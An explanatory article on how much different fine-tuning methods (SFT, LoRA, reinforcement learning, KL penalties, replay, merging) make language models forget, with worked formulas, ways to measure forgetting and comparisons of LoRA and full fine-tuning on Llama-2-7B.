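# How Much Different Fine-Tuning Methods Make Language Models Forget

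## What does it mean for fine-tuning to make a model forget?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it by fitting its weights to a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task or domain, called the target task. Fine-tuning usually makes the model better at the target task, but it can also make the model worse at things the examples don't cover. Researchers call this loss forgetting.

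In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) report a clear case of forgetting. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on roughly 110,000 programming questions with answers. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require a short Python function. The success rate peaked at 0.497 after eight epochs (an epoch is one run through the data), far above where the model began. They also tracked the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks that have little to do with code: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande, where it decides what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge, which tests grade-school science. That average was 0.595 after one epoch, 0.446 after eight and 0.414 after sixteen. A much lighter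 form of fine-tuning on the same data left the average at 0.653 after one epoch, so the first epoch of full fine-tuning had probably already caused some forgetting.

The problem is older than language models. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on addition facts involving one, then on facts involving two. A single training trial on the second set was enough to spoil the network's answers on the first. They named this effect catastrophic interference, but it is now mostly called "catastrophic forgetting".

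### Why training on one task disturbs the rest

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces L fastest. L is computed on a wide range of text during pretraining, but only on the target task during fine-tuning. If that task is programming, the model uses the same weights to write code and to resolve pronouns, so a step that improves its code can damage its ability to resolve pronouns, and the loss doesn't measure that damage.

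Forgetting can occur even in a model with two weights. Let its output be w1·x1 + w2·x2. The old task is to return 1 for the input (1, 0), and the starting weights (1, 0) do that exactly. The new task is to return 3 for the input (1, 1), but the starting weights give 1. The gradient of the error is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at (2, 1). The model now returns the correct output for the new task, but it returns 2 for the old input instead of 1. The weights (1, 2) would have satisfied both tasks, but the loss on the new task is zero at both points, and gradient descent stops at the one nearer the starting weights.

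This damage depends on how much the weights changed by the new training overlap with the weights the old answer depends on. If the new input had been (0, 1), only w2 would have changed and the old answer would have stayed the same. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can work out the overlap in advance, so forgetting is studied mostly by experiment.

Practitioners take some care by default, usually setting the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). The open model OLMo 2, for example, went from a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to where they started, but they also slow learning.

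### The methods

We can treat a model as a probability distribution π over answers y to a prompt x. The starting model, π0 with weights θ0, is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may have only been pretrained, or it may already follow instructions. Its prior abilities are whatever it could do outside the target task.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict given answers token by token. For one prompt and one answer the loss is

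L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with one term for each token of the answer. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.9 adds 0.11. This is the pretraining loss again, as Lambert notes, except that the tokens of the prompt do not count towards it. The answers come from a fixed collection that people or another model wrote. Nothing ties them to what the model in training would have written itself.

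Full fine-tuning means that training may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + (α/r) AB

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, where the rank r is small and α is a scaling constant. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.78 percent as many. In most implementations B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the starting model. Although LoRA trains far fewer parameters, the product AB can change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, but not independently of one another. LoRA doesn't specify a loss, so it can be used with SFT or reinforcement learning.

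Reinforcement learning drops the given answers and uses a score. In the version that matters most here, the model samples an answer and a checker returns a reward r(x, y) of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The objective is the expected reward,

J = E[r(x, y)], with y sampled from π

which for a 0/1 reward is just the probability of a correct answer. Policy-gradient methods raise J by moving the weights along Â ∇ log π(y | x), where the advantage Â measures how much better the sampled answer did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm in many of the experiments on forgetting, samples several answers to the same prompt and sets Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation) within the group. With one correct answer out of four, that answer gets about +1.73 and each of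 the others −0.58. The training data here are on-policy: they come from the model being trained, as it currently stands. SFT data normally do not.

The next method needs a way to express how far a model has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y)/Q(y))

summed over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose the starting model replies "yes" or "no" to some prompt with probability 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model replies "yes" with probability 0.9. Then, in natural logarithms,

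KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

The order of the two distributions matters more as the change gets more extreme. If the probability of "yes" rises to 0.999, KL(π0‖π) rises to 2.76, and it grows without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero. KL(π‖π0) reaches 0.69, its maximum in this example. The first quantity is therefore sensitive to answers the fine-tuned model has stopped giving, while the second reacts strongly to answers it now gives that the starting model hardly ever gave. Writers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but those labels are only meaningful once one knows which distribution is the target.

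A KL penalty puts such a divergence into the reinforcement learning objective. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write it as

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The best distribution under this objective is proportional to π0(y) exp(r(x, y)/β). In the yes/no example, with a reward of 1 for "yes", a β of 1 puts the optimum at 0.73 for "yes", and a β of 0.1 puts it above 0.9999. So the penalty ranges from a firm brake to almost nothing, depending on one number. In practice the training program estimates the divergence by averaging log π(y | x) − log π0(y | x) over the answers that the model samples during training. Those answers respond to prompts from the target task. Any protection for behaviour on other prompts is indirect.

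Replay mixes old data, or data like it, into the fine-tuning set. With a share ρ of old data the loss becomes

L = (1 − ρ) L(target) + ρ L(old)

and prior abilities now have a term of their own. In the two-weight model, adding the old example at any share above zero (and below one) moves the resting point from (2, 1) to (1, 2), where both tasks are right. Language models are less obliging, partly because no manageable sample stands in for everything the model could do before. Biderman and colleagues mention two usual sources for the old data: a stored buffer, or text that a model generates during training. The idea also carries over to reinforcement learning. Lambert describes how OpenAI, in training its early instruction-following model InstructGPT, added a term to the objective that rewarded high probability on pretraining text, in order to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

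Merging works on the weights after training has finished. In its simplest form it takes a weighted average of the starting model and the fine-tuned one,

θ(merged) = (1 − λ) θ0 + λ θ

so that λ = 0 gives back the starting model and λ = 1 the fine-tuned one. Halfway between (1, 0) and (2, 1) lie the weights (1.5, 0.5), which return 1.5 on the old input and 2 on the new one. Half the damage has gone, and half the learning with it. That exact proportion holds because the toy model is linear. The output of a real network is not linear in its weights, so a merged model may do better or worse than halfway on either count.

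### Gain, retention and the frontier

Comparing these methods takes two numbers for every run. The gain is the score on the target task after fine-tuning minus the score before. For forgetting, Chen and colleagues choose M other tasks and average the fall in accuracy over them:

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ [accuracy of π0 on task j − accuracy of π on task j]

If scores on two other tasks go from 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.50 and 0.82, the average drop is (0.10 − 0.02)/2 = 0.04. The small improvement on one task offsets part of the loss on the other, so an average drop means little unless we know which tasks it includes. Retention is how much of the model's prior abilities remains after fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues plot it as the average score after fine-tuning, but it can also be reported as a share of the starting model's score.

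Each run of a method, with its own learning rate, length and other settings, then becomes a point on a chart of gain against retention. The method's gain-retention frontier is what remains after removing every point for which another run of the same method has both more gain and more retention. In the programming case, full fine-tuning scored highest on HumanEval at epoch 8, where its average on the other benchmarks was 0.446, so that point is on the frontier. The run of sixteen epochs had a lower HumanEval score and an average of 0.414, so it is off the frontier. A fair account of full fine-tuning would leave that run out, because a practitioner could use the better model from epoch 8 instead.

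Forgetting scores alone can make a fine-tuning method look good just because the model learned little. A model that nobody has fine-tuned forgets nothing, and one trained with a minute learning rate or for only ten steps forgets very little. Biderman and colleagues rightly call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. Chen and colleagues found this problem when they ran SFT on instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using correct answers that the starting model itself had generated. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 10⁻⁴, so it would have looked better on forgetting alone, but the model then failed to reach the same score on the target task, even when they trained it for more epochs.

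Comparisons between methods have the same problem. After four epochs on the programming data, LoRA at rank 16 averaged 0.652 on the three unrelated benchmarks and scored 0.358 on HumanEval. Full fine-tuning at its peak scored 0.446 and 0.497. LoRA is ahead by about 21 points on the unrelated benchmarks, but part of that gap comes from the extra programming ability that full fine-tuning gained, and we can't tell how much from these two runs.

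## How is the loss of abilities measured?

Most studies of forgetting report the average drop over a suite of benchmarks. This is easy to do, and a large drop is good evidence that something went wrong. But gains on some benchmarks can offset losses on others, and the average misses any ability that the suite doesn't test. A score can also fall because the model now answers in a format that the test can't parse.

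### Loss on general text

One alternative does without questions. The experimenter takes ordinary text that the model hasn't trained on, such as web pages or books, and computes how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts it:

rise in loss = (1/T) Σₜ [log π0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

for a text of T tokens. A rise of 0.05 means that the probability of the actual next token has fallen by about 5 percent, taking the geometric mean over the text.

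This measure uses every token, so it responds to changes too small to turn any benchmark answer from right to wrong. It also requires no prompt, answer extraction, or correction for lucky guesses. If the text is sampled from the starting model, the expected rise in loss, summed over the tokens, equals KL(π0‖π), the divergence that some researchers use to predict forgetting.

Loss on general text is good for detecting broad damage, but it is a poor guide to which abilities suffered. Most tokens have little to do with any particular piece of knowledge, so forgetting one fact barely changes the average loss. If the probability of the one token that states the fact falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss at that token rises by log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5, but the average over a text of 1,000 tokens rises by only 0.0045. The loss can also rise when the model has lost no abilities. A model that has learned to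 write like a chat assistant will probably give web pages a lower probability, even if it can still answer every question it could answer before.

### Counting the questions that flip

Facts aren't interchangeable. Remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, as Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out. They therefore compare the two models question by question. Write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A question that goes from 1 to 0 counts as forgetting, and one that goes from 0 to 1 counts as backward transfer, meaning that the new training improved an old ability. With N questions,

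F = (number of 1→0 flips)/N

BT = (number of 0→1 flips)/N

The ordinary drop in accuracy is F − BT, which is why it can hide so much.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning and 700 afterwards. Its average accuracy hasn't changed, but it now gets 80 questions wrong that it used to get right (F is 8 percent) and 80 right that it used to get wrong (BT is also 8 percent). It was right both times on 620 questions and wrong both times on 220.

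Some of those flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every lucky guess there should then be k − 1 unlucky ones, so at accuracy a, the share of questions that the model got right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). In the example, 300 wrong answers imply 100 lucky ones, and the model really knew 600. The correction subtracts the flips expected from chance:

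F(chance) = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F(true) = max(F − F(chance), 0)

The formula for backward transfer is the same with "before" and "after" swapped. Here F(chance) is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, which leaves 5 percent, or about 50 questions lost and 50 gained. The most that the model could have forgotten is the share it knew at the start, (k·a_before − 1)/(k − 1) = 0.60, so it lost about one in twelve of the things it knew. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80 to 70 percent on four-option questions, puts the corrected value at about 6 percent, but the formula gives 8.)

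This correction may be too small. It treats lucky guesses before fine-tuning and errors after it as independent across the whole test, although both fall mainly on the questions that the model doesn't know. If fine-tuning changed nothing in the example and the model guessed again on the 400 questions it doesn't know, 400 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 75 answers would turn from right to wrong and another 75 from wrong to right. Luck could therefore explain nearly all of the 80 flips in each direction.

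Real models seem to repeat their guesses more often than they would if they guessed afresh each time. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, largely unchanged. Its corrected forgetting is 1.3 percent, whereas fresh guessing at its level of accuracy would leave about 3 percent on four-option questions. When they recomputed forgetting using only answers on which two runs of the same model agreed, the overall pattern stayed the same. Differences of several percentage points between models are therefore probably real, but a corrected value of 1 or 2 percent is hard to tell from noise.

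### Forgetting across kinds of training

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 pairs of public models on nearly 100 sub-benchmarks. Each pair is a model before and after some stage of training. They call forgetting low below 10 percent, moderate from 10 to 20 percent, and high above 20 percent. The table gives corrected totals in percent for a selection of these pairs. "Continued pretraining" means further training on a large body of text from one domain, and "reasoning training" uses SFT or reinforcement learning to teach a model to write out long solutions before it answers.

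| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining, maths | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
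| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ, 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, little data | s1.1, 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, little data | s1.1, 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker3, 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
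| Maths solutions, much data | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

In many of these cases, an average would have shown no loss. Instruction tuning of the 7B Qwen2.5 model, for example, produced 8.2 percent forgetting and 11.0 percent backward transfer, so its average score rose by about three points.

The worst results come from models that trained heavily on a narrow domain, such as OpenMath2 and the Nemotron code models. Models that trained on a broader mix, such as OpenThinker3, mostly forgot less. Size also helped in some families: forgetting in the s1.1 models fell from 7.7 percent at 7B to 5.3 at 14B and 3.9 at 32B. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the data matter more than the objective. But they compared finished models from different developers, which differ in starting model, data and amount of training,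 and nobody matched them for how much they had learned. That makes it fairly weak evidence about the methods themselves. (They list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruct model, but the starting scores they give for it are those of the base Llama 3.1.)

In the breakdown by subject, "culture" shows the largest losses in several models, reaching 25.3 percent for Llama 3.1 Instruct, compared with 7.6 percent for liberal arts. But the category consists of only two small tests, one on whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge.

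### What a model can do, does by default and does reliably

All of these measures treat forgetting as a loss of right answers. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, use a broader definition that includes any harmful drift in behaviour. They sort abilities into three groups:

- CAN is what the model can do when someone prompts it well. It covers knowledge, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rewording, unfamiliar topics and other languages.
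- WILL is what the model does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- HOW is how reliably the model carries out a request. It covers instructions, output formats, tool calls, commitments over several turns, long inputs and citations.

The suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model. Thede and colleagues used it to test seven instruction-tuned models after training them further on legal or medical data. The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters. They compared SFT, which they call instruction fine-tuning, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to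 the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

SFT caused a much larger loss than DPO. In a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size, SFT lowered scores by 12.66 percent on average and DPO by 2.71 percent. Two methods with the same learning rate don't necessarily learn the same amount, but in the main experiments Thede and colleagues chose a separate rate for each method so that both reached similar scores in the target domain, and the loss from DPO was still only 2.43 percent. GRPO, which they tried on the medium-sized models with legal data, caused about as much loss as DPO on average, but more in the HOW group for some models.

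The average conceals large differences between abilities and between model families. These are some of the changes after SFT on legal data, in percent, averaged over model sizes:

| Group | Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | Knowledge and skills | −4.3 | −11.3 | stable |
| WILL | Answering incomplete requests | −17.5 | −54.9 | unaffected |
| WILL | Coverage of relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
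| WILL | Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| HOW | Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Maths and code account for most of the loss in knowledge and skills. Ability in other languages fell by as much as 29.4 percent for Llama but hardly changed for Gemma. Use of information in the prompt and faithfulness to evidence fell only slightly in all model families. In the HOW group, the ability to keep track of earlier commitments in a conversation fell most, by 16.6 percent for Llama and 10.2 percent for Gemma, while the ability to handle long inputs fell little.

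Running DPO after SFT restored some of the abilities that SFT had weakened. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and its coverage of relevant information went from 14.1 percent below the starting model to 4.8 percent above it. LoRA at lower ranks, like merging, preserved more of the old abilities but produced smaller gains in the legal domain.

An average over all metrics counts changes in style as losses. If a model's answers become 39 percent shorter, the average treats that as a loss, even though some users would prefer shorter answers and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is harmful. Part of the gap between SFT and DPO therefore probably reflects style. Relative changes also exaggerate losses on hard tests. A fall from 10 points to 7 is a 30 percent loss, which CapTrack classes as "catastrophic", while a fall from 80 to 77 is a loss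 of under 4 percent, which it classes as "minor".

### When the score falls but the knowledge remains

A benchmark usually uses a small program to find the answer in the model's output. If the output has an unexpected form, the program marks it wrong. Harmon and colleagues found code models that put the right answer into a variable and then printed the variable, and others that gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. The Qwen2.5 code models appeared to have forgotten a lot when tested with a plain chat prompt, but much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

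Refusals have the same effect. A test score is the product of two shares:

score = (share of questions with a readable answer) × (accuracy on those questions)

If a model that used to answer every question now answers only 90 percent of them, but is still right on 70 percent of those it answers, its score falls from 70 to 63 percent. Reporting the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers separately would show this, though the questions a model still answers may be the easier ones. Shorter answers can also lower the score, though less obviously. SFT on legal data cut the number of reasoning steps in Llama's answers by 13.6 percent, according to Thede and colleagues, and a model that works through fewer steps may fail hard problems it could otherwise solve.

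Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of loss in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They propose that a drop in performance often reflects damage to "task alignment", the link between what a model knows and the task it has to perform, while the knowledge survives. In their experiments with synthetic data, the first few optimization steps on a new task were enough to cause the drop. Freezing the model's bottom layers reduced it.

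Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show that a model can lose access to facts and then regain some of it without seeing them again in training. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered, and then declined slowly. Someone who tested the model only at the low point would have concluded that it had lost nearly all of A.

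Palit and colleagues reproduce this in a much simpler network that maps a key (whom the fact is about) to a value (the answer). Every key has a shared part μ and an individual part e:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The network turns each key into a hidden state h and reads the answer from it. Training on the new facts moves the hidden state of every old fact by approximately

dh/dt = −α δ

where δ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on the individual old fact, so all the old states shift together. If the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, this shift favours that half for every question, and facts whose answers lie in the other half lose out. Their order within their own half barely changes, however. At the low point, most old facts in A still had the correct answer ranked first among the answers in that half.

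The recovery depends on normalization, a standard transformer operation that here fixes the length of the hidden state. Without it, the collapse is permanent. Because the length is fixed, a large shift shared by all facts shrinks the part of the hidden state that identifies each one. This helps at first, because those parts still point to wrong answers for the new facts. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so gradient descent reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up throughout training and cause the slow decline that remains.

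The pattern appears only with fairly special data. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the simple network showed only gradual forgetting. Palit and colleagues also report that removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model, but recall recovered by itself only when the subjects of the new facts gave no hint of their answers. Longer training is therefore not a reliable way to restore what a model has forgotten.

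There are several ways to test whether a loss is spurious:

- **Few-shot prompts.** The tester puts a few solved examples before the question, which shows the model the expected form. If the score returns, the knowledge was there. This works badly for tests of truthfulness or safety, as Harmon and colleagues note, because the examples themselves influence the behaviour under test.
- **Likelihood scoring.** The tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and ignores what it would actually write. Suppose a code model starts its answer with a code block with probability 0.9, and gives 0.02 to the correct letter B and 0.005 to each of the other three. A program that looks for a letter finds none, but likelihood scoring marks B as correct. The method is less suitable for problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.
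- **A better reader.** Harmon and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extract the answers. This reduced the extreme losses of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct but left the overall trends as they were, which suggests that unreadable answers explain some outliers and not forgetting in general.
- **Brief retraining.** The tester trains the model on a few old examples and tests it on different ones. Palit and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with showing that this can undo spurious forgetting. If unrelated facts come back that weren't in the retraining data, the model must have kept them. For a skill such as arithmetic the test needs a control, because a model without the skill might learn some of it from the same examples.

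The kind of forgetting may not matter to a user who gets a wrong answer, but it matters a great deal to a developer, because a better prompt or a short extra training run may fix a spurious loss of ability.

### How the choice of tests affects the ranking

Multiple-choice and free-form tests can give conflicting results even on the same subject. Harmon and colleagues used both to test mathematics. With guesses removed, OpenMath2's score fell from 30.5 to 15.0 percent on multiple-choice questions but rose from 3.7 to 16.5 percent on free-form problems. The 14B Nemotron code model's score fell from 73.8 to 69.4 percent on multiple choice and rose from 33.3 to 47.6 percent on free-form problems. Training on long written solutions helps with problems that require one, but it can make a model less likely to end its response with the letter of an answer choice. The tests also differ in content,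 so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to format. The free-form set consists mainly of competition problems, while the multiple-choice set includes school statistics and formal logic.

Low starting scores also make comparisons harder. OpenMath2's forgetting on free-form maths was only 1.9 percent, the lowest figure for any of its subjects. But the starting model solved 3.7 percent of those problems, so after fine-tuning it failed about half of the ones it had solved before.

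Which method looks best depends on the mix of tests in the suite, because the drops in score are averaged across tests. For example, method P might lower the score on each knowledge test by 6 points and leave instruction-following scores unchanged, while method Q lowers each knowledge score by 2 points and each instruction-following score by 6. With three knowledge tests and one instruction-following test, P's average drop is 4.5 points and Q's is 3, so Q looks better. With one knowledge test and three instruction-following tests, P looks better, with an average drop of 1.5 points compared with 5 for Q.

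When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training data with general instruction data, they found slightly more forgetting in maths and reasoning but less when they reworded the prompts. Instruction following became a little worse and output formats more reliable. A study that tested only some of these abilities could have favoured either dataset, or missed forgetting altogether. After training on legal data, for example, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 percent.

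## Does low-rank adaptation forget less than full fine-tuning?

In most published comparisons, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it often learns less too. When both methods learn the same amount, the size of LoRA's remaining advantage depends largely on the training data. Biderman and colleagues found that this advantage was large after training on programming questions, small after further pretraining on code, and almost absent in mathematics.

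### The experiments on Llama-2-7B

All runs started from Llama-2-7B and used one of four datasets. Two contain questions with answers. One is the set of programming questions from the earlier example (73 million tokens), and the other is MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 maths problems with worked solutions (103 million tokens). Runs on these two lasted 1 to 16 epochs. The other two are much larger datasets for continued pretraining, one of Python code and one of web pages about mathematics, and runs on them used up to 20 billion tokens.

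HumanEval measured programming, and GSM8K measured maths with a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. The retention score is again the average of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

For each dataset and training length, Biderman and colleagues trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Most papers on LoRA use ranks between 8 and 64. A rank-256 adapter is large. On this model it trains about 640 million weights, nearly a tenth of the total.

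They also searched for a good learning rate for each method. In runs of two epochs, LoRA did best at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the programming questions and 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the maths problems, while full fine-tuning did best at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate. None of the other rates they tried came within 10 percent of its best score, whereas two or three came that close for full fine-tuning.

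After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.263 on HumanEval and 0.545 on retention, while LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.224 and 0.617. On the programming questions, their best HumanEval scores were almost identical, at 0.497 for full fine-tuning and 0.498 for LoRA at rank 256. The reported retention scores for this dataset are 0.414 for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64, but these come from sixteen-epoch runs, which continued well past the point where full fine-tuning scored best. In mathematics, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 had nearly the same retention scores, at 0.613 and 0.616 respectively after continued pretraining, and 0.559 and 0.567 after sixteen epochs of maths problems.

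### Comparing runs that learned about as much

These figures reflect differences in gain as well as method. The table pairs runs that match as closely as possible on either target score or retention. "Target" is HumanEval for code and GSM8K for maths.

| Training data | Method | Length | Target | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | Full | 4B tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 20B tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
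| Programming questions | Full | 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | Full | 4B tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 16B tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| Maths problems | Full | 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |

In continued pretraining on code, most of LoRA's advantage in retention disappears when we compare runs that learned about the same amount. The gap was 7.2 points after 20 billion tokens, but it's only 1.8 points if we stop full fine-tuning at 4 billion, when it had learned about as much as LoRA ever did. LoRA might also have learned more code, and forgotten more, with a higher learning rate. The paper lists 10⁻⁵ for both methods on this dataset, but LoRA got a higher rate than full fine-tuning in the maths runs.

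On the programming questions, matching has the opposite effect and widens the retention gap. Rank 256 was 10.3 points ahead of full fine-tuning after sixteen epochs, but its lead was 18.5 points when comparing each method's best run. Full fine-tuning needed eight epochs to reach the HumanEval score that rank 256 reached in four, and its retention fell throughout.

This is the best evidence that LoRA can forget less without learning less, although it comes from single training runs and a test with only 164 problems. The tie on HumanEval holds at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes the model stick closely to its most probable tokens. At 0.8, where answers vary more, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA at rank 256 when both had trained for four epochs. But that full fine-tuning run had a retention score of only 0.512, about 12 points below LoRA, so a modest error in matching the two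 methods' gains wouldn't close the gap in retention.

A lower learning rate might give full fine-tuning a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than these runs show, closing some of its gap with LoRA. Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates based on target-task scores, and their trade-off curves vary training length and rank but not learning rate. Chen and colleagues found with SFT that a lower rate can reduce forgetting, though with a somewhat smaller gain on the target task.

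In continued pretraining on maths, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on both learning and retention. After 4 billion tokens, it had a higher GSM8K score than LoRA reached at any training length, and it retained more than LoRA did when LoRA's GSM8K score peaked. After 20 billion tokens, its GSM8K score had risen from 0.145 to 0.293, and its retention score was still 0.618. Biderman and colleagues point out that the maths pages consist mostly of English sentences, and the model forgot less on them than on any of the other three datasets. There was therefore little forgetting for LoRA's restriction to prevent, but the restriction still limited what the model could learn.

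The results are closer on the maths problems. At the same retention, full fine-tuning was 1.6 points ahead on GSM8K, or about 21 problems. However, LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.624 after four epochs with a retention score of 0.608, slightly higher than full fine-tuning's retention at any training length. The paper concludes that full fine-tuning has the better trade-off here. That may be right, but each setting was run only once and the differences are a point or two, so I wouldn't choose a method on this basis.

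The title *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* therefore describes only some of these results. On the programming questions, LoRA at a high rank learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. In continued pretraining on maths, it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot roughly the same amount.

On a fifth dataset, Tülu-v2-mix, the result depended on when training stopped. The dataset has about 326,000 examples of conversation, maths, science and code, like the mixtures that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had a retention score of 0.660, higher than the LoRA models' 0.649 to 0.653. After six epochs, full fine-tuning had 0.621, lower than LoRA's 0.629, 0.647 and 0.657 at ranks 256, 64 and 16. But full fine-tuning was at its best after two epochs on nearly every measure, so a developer would have had little reason to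 continue to the point where LoRA retained more.

### Rank, training length and other restraints

A higher rank lets LoRA change the weights in more independent ways, so the rank works as a control: raising it usually increases both learning and forgetting. These are the results on the programming questions:

| Method | HumanEval, 4 epochs | Retention, 4 epochs | Retention, 8 epochs | Retention, 16 epochs |
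|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.609 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.509 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.446 | 0.414 |

Rank gives only coarse control over forgetting. At four epochs, going from rank 64 to rank 256 added 8 points on HumanEval and reduced retention hardly at all. At sixteen epochs, rank 256 retained slightly more than rank 64. Training length mattered more than rank in this range. The rank-256 model lost nearly 8 points of retention between the fourth and eighth epochs without improving on its best HumanEval score.

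Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 if memory allows, with adapters on all the weight matrices of the transformer blocks. They also recommend setting α to twice the rank, since with a fixed α, LoRA's correction would shrink as the rank rises. They advise against LoRA for continued pretraining.

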